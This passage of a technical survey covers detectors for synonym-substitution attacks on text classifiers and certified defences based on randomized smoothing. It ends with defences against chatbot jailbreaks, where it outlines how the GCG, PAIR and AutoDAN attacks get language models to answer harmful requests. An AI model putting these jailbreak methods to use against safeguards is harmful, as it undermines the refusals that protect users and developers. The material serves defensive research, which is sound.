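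## Removing or masking words and measuring the change

FGWS, RS&V and VoteTRANS all depend on a source of synonyms, and some do much worse when the attacker's words come from a different source. A defender can avoid this dependence by removing or masking a word and measuring how the classifier's output changes. Synonym substitution attacks usually change only a few words, so those words probably contribute heavily to the wrong prediction.

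### Word-level differential reaction

Mosca and colleagues take the label p that the classifier predicts for a text x and replace one word, xᵢ, with an "unknown word" marker. They then compute the word-level differential reaction (WDR) from the logits z of the new text, written x∖xᵢ:

WDR(xᵢ) = zₚ(x∖xᵢ) − max { zⱼ(x∖xᵢ) : j ≠ p }

This is the margin by which the original label's score still exceeds the highest score of any other label. A negative value means that hiding the word changes the label.

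In one example, an attack turns a negative film review positive by changing "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke". The table gives the margins for four words:

| Hidden word | Margin, original review | Margin, attacked review |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

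Hiding either of the attacker's words restores the negative label. In the original review, "negative" still leads by a wide margin when "worst" is hidden. Hiding words that the attacker didn't change also affects the two reviews differently. Hiding "absolutely" reduces the original review's margin by 0.03 and the attacked review's by 3.23, so the attacked text is less stable as a whole.

The detector computes WDR for every word, sorts the values and pads the list with zeros to a fixed length. XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, then uses the list to classify the text as clean or attacked. Mosca and colleagues also tried five other kinds of classifier, and all six had F1 scores between 90.4% and 92.4%. The first three values in the sorted list influenced the XGBoost detector most, which is consistent with attacks that change two or three words.

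### Transfer to unseen attacks

WDR is trained on attacked texts, so its value depends on how well it detects attacks it wasn't trained on. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them altered by PWWS to fool DistilBERT, and tested it in other settings without retraining. They report F1 and the share of attacks caught. The false positive rates below are estimates from those two figures, assuming that F1 is averaged over clean and attacked texts, as it is in their separate test of thresholds.

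| Texts | Attack | Attacks caught | Clean texts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IMDb | PWWS (same as training) | 94.2% | 10% |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 97.3% | 9% |
| IMDb | Improved genetic attack | 95.5% | 18% |
| IMDb | BAE | 96.3% | 20% |
| AG News | PWWS | 96.1% | 10% |
| AG News | BAE | 95.4% | 33% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 85.1% | 36% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 82.2% | 44% |

WDR still detects nearly all attacks on the longer texts, including the BAE attacks that FGWS often missed. Its F1 averaged about nine points higher than FGWS's across 28 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack. But it flags many more clean texts in some settings than in others.

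Part of this variation probably comes from the test sets, which pair each attacked text with its original. In the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, BAE changed BERT's prediction on only 14% of the AG News items that BERT had classified correctly, while PWWS changed it on 57%. The originals of successful BAE attacks were therefore likely already close to the decision boundary. Short reviews are also a problem, because the prediction for a clean one may depend on a single word as heavily as the prediction for an attacked one does.

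A defender can lower the detector's threshold to catch more attacks. In a test on IMDb, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.15 raised the share of attacks caught from 95.2% to 98.4%, but also raised the false positive rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. The share of flagged texts that were actually attacks fell from about 90% to 85%. Mosca and colleagues call the loss of precision small, but they average precision over both classes.

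WDR runs the classifier once per word, which is slow for long messages. Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work and warned that their method could inspire attacks that don't rely on a few influential words.

### Filling the gap with a language model

An "unknown word" marker makes a sentence unlike ordinary writing, so the classifier's output may change for that reason alone. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, fill each gap with a plausible word before classifying the text again. Their method, MLMD, uses RoBERTa to predict these words. Like BERT, RoBERTa is a masked language model, a network trained to predict hidden words from their context.

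For a text of n words, MLMD hides each word in turn and inserts RoBERTa's three most likely choices one at a time, which gives 3n complete copies. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

S(x) = (copies with the same label as x) / 3n

MLMD flags the text if S(x) falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary writing occupies a limited region of all possible texts and that an attack pushes a text out of this region. RoBERTa was trained on ordinary writing, so the words it predicts should move an attacked text back toward the region and leave a clean text where it was.

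The MLMD experiments used 500 clean texts and their 500 attacked versions for each combination of dataset, classifier and attack. With a BERT classifier on AG News, MLMD correctly classified 98.3% of texts as clean or attacked under TextFooler and 93.8% under DeepWordBug, compared with 97.0% and 90.7% for WDR. On IMDb with BERT, the two methods were almost equal under TextFooler and PWWS. MLMD's largest advantage on IMDb was with ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, where it scored 94.7% under PWWS and WDR scored 80.1%.

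Zhang and colleagues also ran MLMD without the filling step, giving the classifier the masked texts directly. With BERT on AG News, detection accuracy fell from 95.9% to 93.1% against PWWS and from 93.8% to 89.3% against DeepWordBug. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from masking alone, and the language model adds a few points. Using probabilities instead of labels made little difference, so a defender could apply MLMD to a classifier that returns only labels.

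MLMD needs 129 classifications for an average AG News item of 43 words and 645 for an average IMDb review of 215 words, in addition to the runs of RoBERTa. It requires no training in its simplest form, but Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy, and finding that threshold requires attacked texts.

Zhang and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but don't test any. They argue that an attacker would need a text that fools the classifier and still scores as normal under the masked language model, and that these aims conflict. This argument is weakest for two attacks they didn't test, BAE and BERT-Attack, which take their substitutes from a masked language model's predictions.

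### Adding one fixed perturbation

A defender who doesn't know which word matters has to hide each one in turn, which takes many runs of the classifier. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) present a method called UAPAD in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*. It applies the same disturbance to every text and needs only two runs of the classifier per text.

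A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that makes a classifier err on most inputs. Before a network processes a text, it converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. A slightly changed embedding need not correspond to any real word. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a version in which the attacker adds the same small vector to every token's embedding, because texts vary in length. UAPAD uses this kind of perturbation to test whether a text is adversarial.

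To calculate the vector δ, Gao and colleagues start from unrelated text and adjust its embeddings until the classifier is more than 85% confident in some label. They then change δ step by step to increase the classifier's error on these inputs, keeping the length of δ fixed, until adding it gives most of them the same label. This requires the classifier's internal parameters but none of its training data. For each incoming text x, UAPAD compares the classifier's labels for x and x + wδ, where w sets the strength of the change, and flags the text if they differ. Gao and colleagues expect attacked text to lie closer to the decision boundary, so a smaller change should be enough to move it across.

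With w fixed at 0.5 and a BERT classifier, UAPAD correctly identified 95.8% of AG News items, 84.1% of IMDb reviews and 83.7% of SST-2 sentences as adversarial or clean when the attack was TextFooler. Counting failed attacks as adversarial texts lowered these figures to 88.6%, 78.3% and 80.7%. Processing 1,500 SST-2 sentences took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 for ordinary classification.

Gao and colleagues publish no false positive rates. They also generated their attacks from texts in the training sets. Classifiers are usually more confident on texts they were trained on, so if the clean texts also came from the training sets, new messages may cause more false alarms. They tested UAPAD only on static attacks. An attacker could also try to discredit a detector by making it flag harmless text.

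### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

WDR, MLMD and UAPAD all measure changes in the classifier's output. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure changes in its internal representation of the text instead. The paper was accepted for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026. GPS works as follows:

1. Run the classifier and average the outputs of its final layer over all tokens. The result, e, is an embedding of the whole text.
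2. Rank the words by importance. In the best version, a word's score is the size of the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the word's embedding. It estimates how strongly a small change to the word would affect the prediction.
3. Mask the K most important words one at a time and compute a new text embedding, eₖ, for each. Tuck and Verma set K to 20.
4. Calculate the sensitivity of each masked word as the cosine distance between the two embeddings:

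 sₖ = 1 − (e · eₖ) / (‖e‖ ‖eₖ‖)

5. Write down two numbers for every word in the text, its sensitivity and its importance, with zeros for words outside the top K.
6. Pass this sequence to a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence in both directions, which labels the text clean or attacked.

The cosine distance is 0 if masking a word leaves the direction of the embedding unchanged. In the example sentence "The film was severely awful", "awful" has a sensitivity of 0.014. After an attack replaces it with "terrible", the new word has a sensitivity of 0.028, compared with 0.010 for "film" and 0.012 for "severely".

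Tuck and Verma tested all 18 combinations of three datasets (AG News, IMDb and Yelp reviews), three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug) and two classifiers (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). For each combination, they generated 5,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them attacked. On average, attacked texts were 1.89 times as sensitive to masking as clean ones, but in about one in nine experiments they were no more sensitive.

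GPS was compared with two other detectors that use gradients. TextShield feeds several gradient-based importance measures into four recurrent networks. The sharpness detector searches for the small local change that most increases the classifier's loss, and flags texts whose loss rises steeply. The next table shows the published accuracy figures for each attack, averaged over the six settings.

| Attack | GPS, random words | GPS, gradient ranking | TextShield | Sharpness |
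|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-Attack | 71.0% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 78.3% | 89.4% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 92.9% | 85.4% | 84.9% |
| All | 77.5% | 88.5% | 84.2% | 85.7% |

GPS with gradient ranking has the best average, mostly because of its lead on misspellings. It beat both rivals in nine of the 18 settings and tied for first in one, but it never came first against BERT-Attack, which chooses substitutes that fit their context. Its reported accuracy of more than 85% is an average, and its accuracy in individual settings ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. The TextShield figures come from Tuck and Verma's reconstruction because TextShield's code was not available.

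GPS transferred well between datasets. When trained on attacked Yelp reviews, it scored an F1 of 87.8% on IMDb, compared with 88.3% on Yelp. Transfer between attacks depended on which attack was used for training and which for testing. Training on TextFooler gave 91.5% on DeepWordBug, but training on DeepWordBug gave only 64.9% on BERT-Attack, where the sharpness detector reached 83.9%. Training GPS only on misspellings therefore gives little protection against fluent word swaps.

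GPS masks a fixed number of words, so a long message needs no more classifier runs than a short one. Masking five words retained over 98% of the performance of masking 50. However, GPS needs access to the classifier's internals and a training set of successful attacks.

Tuck and Verma left failed attacks out of both training and testing. Yoo and colleagues found that including them had little effect on detecting attacks that rarely fail, such as TextFooler and PWWS on IMDb, but sharply reduced detection of subtler attacks such as BAE. Some failed attempts are almost identical to clean text. Missing them does no harm in a spam filter, because the classifier's label is still correct, but it matters to an analyst who wants to exclude manipulated reviews.

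Tuck and Verma report no adaptive attack on GPS. An attacker could continue changing words past the decision boundary, as in earlier tests on other detectors, or look for substitute words that keep the embedding stable under masking.

### Why random masking gives almost the same ratio

Tuck and Verma also masked 20 words chosen at random. Attacked texts were then 1.88 times as sensitive as clean ones, compared with 1.93 times when gradients selected the words. But the detector's average accuracy was 11 points lower with random words, as the table shows.

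The similar ratios suggest that the instability affects the whole text. Twenty random words are less than a tenth of an average IMDb review, so most of them will be words the attacker never touched. If only the altered words were unusually sensitive, random masking should give a much lower ratio on long texts. "Absolutely" in Mosca and colleagues' example behaves the same way. This is probably because an attacked text often lies near the decision boundary, where losing any evidence can shift its representation towards another category.

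A ratio of averages is also a poor measure of how well a detector can separate individual texts. Attacked texts can be twice as sensitive as clean ones on average even if many of them fall within the clean texts' range. Masking the altered words probably gives a clearer signal. On Yelp reviews with up to six altered words, the gradient ranking placed over 80% of those words in its top 20. On AG News and Yelp, rankings that were better at finding altered words also tended to give better detection, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.72 (1 would mean identical orderings).

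However, the random version also replaces the gradient scores with an importance of 1 for each selected word and 0 for every other word, so the BiLSTM loses both the scores and the better choice of words. Tuck and Verma did not test random words with their real gradient scores, so their results don't show how much of the 11 points comes from each change.

The pattern also varies by task. On IMDb reviews attacked by DeepWordBug, random masking reached about 93% accuracy and gradient ranking about 96%. General instability was nearly enough there. IMDb showed no significant correlation between finding the altered words and detecting the attack, and neither did DeepWordBug across the three datasets. (Masking random words has another use in randomized smoothing, where it can support proofs.)

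### Density estimation, a detector without a transformation

A defender may be able to detect an attacked text without altering it if the text already has an unusual internal representation. Robust density estimation, a detector by Yoo and colleagues, runs the classifier once, takes the features from the last layer, and measures how far they lie from those of ordinary texts with the same predicted label.

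It first uses kernel principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising data, to reduce the features from 768 numbers to 100. For each label, it then estimates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the reduced features of training texts. A few odd texts can distort these estimates, so it fits them to the most tightly clustered subset. For a new text with reduced features v, the distance is

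D² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary texts vary little. The detector flags a text with a large distance, which corresponds to a low estimated density. It needs training texts but no examples of attacks.

With BERT and a false positive rate of 10%, the method caught 96.6% of TextFooler attacks on IMDb, 95.8% on AG News and 66.1% on SST-2. Without the summarising step or outlier removal, it caught 86.3% on IMDb and 77.8% on AG News.

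Attacks that continued past the decision boundary weakened the detector more with RoBERTa than with BERT. When Yoo and colleagues let the search run until RoBERTa was 90% confident in the wrong label, the AUROC on IMDb fell from 98.6 to 92.9 under TextFooler and from 97.2 to 92.0 under PWWS. Adjusting the classifier with 80 earlier attacks raised both to 94.5. When the search ran until RoBERTa was 99% confident, the texts evaded the detector, but they had more grammatical errors and their meaning changed more.

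Gao and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of density estimation with one of the probes, UAPAD. They report higher accuracy for UAPAD in eight of nine settings that include only successful attacks, but their figures for density estimation on long texts are well below what Yoo and colleagues' results imply. When failed attacks are included, their density estimation results for IMDb are almost identical to those for SST-2, even in the decimals, which suggests a copying error.

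The next table compares detection accuracy on TextFooler attacks against a BERT classifier. The first row assumes equal numbers of clean and attacked texts and the fixed false positive rate of 10%, which together limit accuracy to 95%.

| Detector | Classifier runs per text | IMDb | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Density estimation, from Yoo and colleagues | 1 | 93.3% | 92.9% | 78.1% |
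| Density estimation, tested by Gao and colleagues | 1 | 83.2% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| UAPAD | 2 | 84.1% | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| WDR, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 1 per word | 94.8% | 97.0% | lower than MLMD |
| MLMD | 3 per word | 94.6% | 98.3% | 90.1% |

The test sets differ, and WDR and MLMD had the advantage of training or tuning on attacked texts. Even so, hundreds of extra classifications seem to improve detection very little on long reviews. Extra classifications help much more on single sentences. The published figures imply that MLMD caught about 92% of attacks on SST-2 at a false positive rate of about 12%, while density estimation caught 66% at 10%. MLMD needs around 60 classifications for an average SST-2 sentence, about a tenth of what it needs for a full review.

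## Randomized smoothing and what it can prove

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far against particular attack programs, so a better search might still defeat them. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that holds whatever search the attacker uses. The defender classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the majority label. RS&V also votes over random copies, but it offers no proof. In smoothing, the random changes are chosen so that the defender can calculate how many votes a small edit could shift. If the winning label leads by more than that, no such edit can change the result. Researchers call this proof a certificate.

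### SAFER: any number of swaps from a known list

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) assumes that the attacker may replace every word in a text, but only with synonyms from a table that the defender also has. Two words count as synonyms in this table if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8.

To make a copy, SAFER replaces each word with a random member of its perturbation set, which holds up to 100 related words. A word and its synonym usually have similar sets. Let q(x) be the smallest overlap between the set of the word x and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set's size. If the attacker swaps words throughout the text, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

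Q = 1 − q(x₁) · q(x₂) · … · q(xₙ)

The winning label can lose at most Q and the runner-up can gain at most Q, so SAFER certifies the text if the winner leads by more than 2Q. If three words have an overlap of 0.95 and all the others have an overlap of 1, then Q = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, and the winner must lead by more than 0.285.

Many words have an overlap of 1. SAFER links words through chains of synonyms, and when a linked group has fewer than 100 members, each member has the whole group as its perturbation set. Swapping one member for another therefore doesn't change the vote. The typo encodings of Jones and colleagues work in much the same way.

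With BERT as the classifier, SAFER certified the correct label for 87.35% of IMDB reviews. TextFooler had reduced the accuracy of an unprotected BERT from 91% to 20.1%. The size of the perturbation sets, K, determines the balance between accuracy and proof. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues measured:

| Largest set size, K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
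| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

On a collection of Amazon texts, the same network reached a certified accuracy of only 24.92%, though the best earlier method had managed 14.00%.

The certificate holds only if every substituted word comes from the defender's table. Attacks such as BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug are not restricted to that table.

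### RanMASK: any replacement, but a limited number

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, assume instead that the attacker may replace a word with anything, including a misspelling, but may change only a limited number of words and may not add or remove any. Their defence, RanMASK, hides a random selection of words in each copy of the text and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. They first train the classifier on masked texts so that it can work with the few words that remain.

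Suppose a text has n words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker has changed d. The certificate follows in four steps:

1. Choose the same k positions in the original and the altered text. If none of them holds a changed word, the two masked copies are identical and get the same label.
2. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k positions out of n, and C(n − d, k) of them avoid every change. A random copy therefore misses all the changes with probability C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).
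3. Only the remaining copies can get a different label. Their share is Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).
4. In the worst case, the attacker turns all of these copies against the winning label and reduces its vote share from p to p − Δ. If p − Δ is still above one half, the label cannot change.

For a text of 100 words with 10 kept in each copy, the certificate requires these vote shares:

| Words changed | Probability that a copy misses every change | Vote share must exceed |
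|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.691 |
| 5 | 0.584 | 0.916 |
| 6 | 0.522 | 0.978 |
| 7 | 0.467 | Impossible |

Even a unanimous vote cannot certify seven changes. The defender can raise this limit by keeping fewer words. With five words kept, the probability of 0.584 applies to ten changes instead of five, but the classifier then has to label each copy from five of the hundred words.

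### How many copies the vote needs

There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 words of a 100-word text, so the defender has to estimate the vote share from a sample of these copies. The sample may favour the winning label by luck, so a certificate uses a lower confidence bound on the share instead of the sample's estimate.

RanMASK calculates the bound with the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the true share at which a result at least this favourable would occur with a small chosen probability, α. If all m copies agree, the bound p satisfies pᵐ = α, so it equals α^(1/m). A two-sided 5% level puts 2.5% on each side, so α is 0.025. Five unanimous copies then give a bound of 0.478 and six give 0.541, so the defender needs at least six copies to establish that the winning label has a true majority, even before allowing for any changed words. In the example above, certifying two changes takes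 at least 10 unanimous copies, and certifying five takes at least 43.

Zeng and colleagues use a one-sided 5% bound, for which five unanimous copies are enough to show a majority, but they draw 5,000 copies per text. With a sample this large, the bound is close to the observed share, so if 95% of the copies agree, the bound is about 94.5%. The certificate can still be wrong, since up to 5% of samples may be misleading enough to produce a false one.

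### Certified and clean accuracy

The next table shows RanMASK's results with RoBERTa. "Words certified" is the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the test texts are certain to keep a correct label, according to Zeng and colleagues.

| Words masked | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, words certified | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, words certified |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
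| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |

A news item contains many words that reveal its topic, so the classifier can still identify its topic with 90% of the words hidden. But the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single word such as "love". If RanMASK hides that word in most copies, most of the votes are based on text that no longer shows the sentiment.

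These figures are weaker than strict proofs. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β, the probability that a copy of the original text gets the winning label given that it includes at least one of the words the attacker will change. This is valid if β is known for those words, but they estimate it as an average over random positions and in practice set it equal to the vote share. An attacker chooses influential words, and copies that keep an influential word are more likely than average to get the right label, so the average is probably too low for those words. In the example with 100 words, the estimate lowers the share needed for five changes from 0.916 to 0.857. Setting β to 1, as Levine and Feizi did in the image method that RanMASK follows, gives the conservative condition derived above.

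Zeng and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifiers directly and found that such tests can overstate robustness. Under TextFooler on AG News, SAFER's accuracy was 78.6% when it counted votes but only 26.1% when it averaged the classifier's logits. For RanMASK, the figures were 68.6% and 13.2% with 5% of words masked, and 51.9% and 47.3% with 90% masked. Changing one word rarely changes a nearly unanimous vote, so an attack guided by small differences in score stalls. Zeng and colleagues recommend that researchers use logits when they evaluate a defence by attacking it.

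### Filling the masks before classifying

RanMASK needs a classifier trained on masked text, which is impractical for a large language model that the defender can only query. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) instead describes prompting the model to fill in the masked words so that the sentence is fluent and keeps its meaning, then using the same model to classify the completed copy. The certificate remains valid because the model fills the gaps using only the masked copy. Whenever the original and altered texts produce the same masked copy, they have the same chances of producing each completed copy.

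Filling in the masked words works poorly at high masking rates, because the few remaining words may not show what the sentence was about and a guess can change its meaning. A follow-up paper, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), got much better results in such cases by removing the masked words instead.

For classifiers that can be trained on masked text, the benefit of filling is less clear. *MaskPure* (2024), another filling method, certified two words on AG News with 60% of words masked and a clean accuracy of 94.0%. This was its best result, and the paper presents the fairly low masking rate as a gain in efficiency. But RanMASK also certified two words at 60%, with a clean accuracy of 95.7%, and certified five at 90%. *MaskPure* calls the comparison not entirely fair.

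Two methods from 2025 extend these ideas. *CluCERT* smooths language models by replacing masked words with similar ones, and uses clustering to clean up the altered copies. *RobustMask* applies random masking to models that rank documents, where an attacker alters a text to raise its rank.

### Insertions and deletions

A RanMASK certificate compares two texts position by position. Inserting one word shifts every later word by one position, so the certificate no longer applies. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers this case by deleting random words from each copy instead of masking them. After enough deletions, texts of different lengths can produce the same copy.

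They measure an attack by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If CERT-ED deletes each word with probability δ, the winner and runner-up have vote shares p₁ and p₂, and the attacker makes r edits of any kind, the label is safe if

p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − δʳ)

With two categories and a deletion rate of 90%, certifying a prediction against two edits requires a vote share of 0.69, and certifying it against five requires 0.91. These thresholds are almost the same as for masking, although CERT-ED allows more kinds of edit. As with RanMASK, the defender uses confidence bounds instead of the exact vote shares.

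Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with RoBERTa on five collections. The table lists clean accuracy and, in brackets, the median number of certified changes, which for RanMASK are substitutions only.

| Texts | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AG News | 94.84% | 93.91% (2) | 93.33% (2) |
| IMDB | 93.47% | 86.87% (2) | 88.26% (2) |
| SpamAssassin emails | 98.02% | 97.65% (6) | 97.81% (6) |
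| LUN (unreliable news) | 99.16% | 97.91% (6) | 98.28% (6) |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 94.22% | 90.10% (7) | 92.07% (8) |

The spam result is encouraging for a practical filter, since smoothing barely reduced accuracy and half of the emails were safe against any six edits, though six edits are few in an email of about 228 words. In one case, an attack fooled an unprotected spam filter by making two edits to an email that CERT-ED had certified for three.

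Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words before the classifier fails, so Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the deletion rate depend on length. This requires a new proof because the original and altered texts may have different rates. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only about four or five more edits, since each additional edit in the CERT-ED results multiplies the number of covered texts by one million to ten million.

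Edit distance also covers reordering, but moving one word uses up two edits, a deletion and an insertion. A paraphrase may change nearly every word and so fall far outside all of these limits. The guarantees of SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, two defences for language models, are also limited.

A certificate also applies to edits that change what the text means. If it covers changes of up to two words, the classifier must give "I love this film" and "I hate this film" the same label whenever it certifies either one. A classifier with large certificates on short reviews would have to ignore words that any reader would notice.

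### Finding the changed words

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) uses the votes to locate the words an attacker has changed. A word's score is the share of the copies containing it that vote for the winning label, divided by the number of words in the text. The classifier has already labelled these copies, so scoring adds only about 0.03 seconds.

An attacker can affect only the copies that contain a changed word, so flipping the label requires getting many of these copies to vote for the new label, which raises the scores of the changed words. Wang and Jia prove that if changing at most T words flips the label, at least a certain number of the changed words must be among the e words with the highest scores. They calculate that number from the votes on the original text. In tests with 80% of the words hidden, 10,000 copies and 99% confidence, the share of changed words guaranteed to be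 among the top e rose as e increased and fell as the attacker changed more words.

Wang and Jia call this certified detection, but it applies only after an attack has succeeded. Every clean text also has words with high scores, so a high score does not mean the text was attacked. A defender who receives only the altered text cannot calculate the guarantee for that message, because the calculation requires the original votes.

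Their other results show how the scores might work in a consistency test. They deleted the top-scoring 10% of words and checked whether the label changed. After TextFooler attacks, it changed for 90.5% of AG News items, 98.0% of IMDb reviews and 68.0% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 17.5%, 60.0% and 36.5% of the clean texts. A test that flagged these changes would be usable on AG News at best.

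### Flagging texts without a certificate

A defender can use smoothing as a detector by accepting a label only if the received text has a certificate for r changed words, and flagging the text otherwise. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that such a detector works for up to 2r changed words.

Suppose the original text has a certificate with the correct label, and the attacker changes up to 2r words. Some intermediate text contains half of the changes and lies within r words of both versions. The original's certificate guarantees that this intermediate text gets the correct label. If the altered text had a certificate with a wrong label, the intermediate text would have to get that label too, which is impossible. So the altered text either keeps the correct label or has no certificate, in which case the detector flags it.

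In the example with 100 words, a threshold of 0.691 certifies two changes. If the same threshold is used for detection, an attacker cannot get a wrong label accepted with four or fewer changes. Certifying four changes directly would require a vote share of 0.848.

The detector also flags clean texts whose vote is too close. With SAFER and BERT on IMDB, at most 12.65% of clean reviews would lack a certificate, which is not much worse than the 9.3% that FGWS flagged. But no combination of swaps from the table can change the label of a certified review. With RanMASK on AG News, requiring a certificate for five words could flag nearly half of the clean items. A requirement of one or two words is more realistic for a filter that handles ordinary mail. A text without a certificate may just be ambiguous, so the flag is a reason for caution but only weak evidence of tampering.

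### What a reliable detector would imply

Tramèr also proves a result in the other direction. He calls a detector robust at distance e if it accepts a clean input with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance e of it. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance e/2:

1. Run the detector on the received input. If the detector accepts the input, return its label.
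2. Otherwise, search all inputs within distance e/2 of the received one for any that the detector accepts, and return the label of the first one found.

If the attacker has moved the input by at most e/2, the search must succeed, because the clean original is within range and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different input first, that input is within e/2 of the received one and so within e of the original, where the detector accepts an input only if the classifier labels it correctly. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect e errors can correct half as many.

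The proof holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), including the number of changed words. So if a detector reliably catches every attack of up to ten changed words, there is a classifier that withstands every attack of up to five. That classifier could be too slow to be practical, because a news item of 43 words with 50 possible substitutes for each has about 300 trillion texts within five changes.

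Tramèr argues that the result matters despite the slowness. Evidence from image classification suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power, and nobody has found a way to make classifiers more robust through slow computation. A claim of very reliable detection should therefore be as surprising as the matching claim about classification. This is the weakest step in his argument because, as he acknowledges, it rests on current evidence and not on a proof.

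He applied the comparison to 14 published image detectors. For each, he added the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the total failure rate. In 12 cases, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose results on ImageNet implied at least 67% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 54%. Most of the 14 teams had tested only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and other researchers later broke many of these defences. When the classifier and the detector both had proven guarantees, their results matched closely. One certified classifier was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images under attack, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice the distance.

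The same arithmetic applies to text. MLMD, the masking detector of Zhang and colleagues, correctly classified 98.3% of AG News items as clean or attacked when TextFooler generated the attacks. With equal numbers of each, its two error rates add up to 3.4%, and the classifier's own errors add about 5%. If this performance held against every attack of up to ten changed words, a slow classifier could correctly label more than 91% of news items no matter which five words an attacker changed. RanMASK, which is designed for this purpose, certifies that level of robustness for only a little over half of them. This gap is a strong reason to treat 98.3% as a result about TextFooler alone, though it does not refute the 91% figure, because certificates understate real robustness.

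The comparison is less exact for text than for images, because replacing any five words can change the true label of a message. The claim that a detector handles only swaps that preserve meaning is more modest, and applying Tramèr's theorem to it would require a distance that counts only such swaps. With a synonym table, that distance can be the number of steps from word to word. A reader's judgment that two texts mean the same thing can't provide such a distance, because a series of small rewordings, each acceptable by itself, can end in a different meaning. Tramèr's theorem therefore sets no comparable limit on detectors of paraphrased messages.

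## Rewriting prompts before a language model reads them

A chatbot has no fixed set of labels, but its developer still wants it to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Several defences apply methods from the earlier sections to prompts. They alter the prompt, run a model or filter on the altered copies, and compare the results or take a vote.

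Three attacks recur in the tests. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses a model's internal parameters to find a string of apparent nonsense that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks written by people and refines them with a genetic algorithm. Unlike GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN produce readable text.

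### SmoothLLM: random edits and a vote

In October 2023, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, reported that GCG suffixes are fragile. Changing about 10% of a suffix's characters reduced its success rate to below 1% for some kinds of edit. Their defence uses this fragility as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change q% of the characters in each at random. The edits can replace scattered characters, insert new ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch.
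2. Send every copy to the language model.
3. Have a judge program label each response as a successful jailbreak or not.
4. Take a majority vote, counting a tie as safe.
5. Return a random response from those that agree with the vote.

Let α be the probability that one edited copy defeats the attack. With N = 10, the probability that the vote defeats it is

P = Σₜ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)¹⁰⁻ᵗ

The sum starts at 5 because of the rule on ties.

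| One copy defeats the attack | The vote defeats the attack |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 |
| 0.8 | 0.994 |

Voting makes a fairly reliable edit very reliable, but it makes a weak edit almost useless. If α is 0.1, a defender would do better to send the model a single edited copy.

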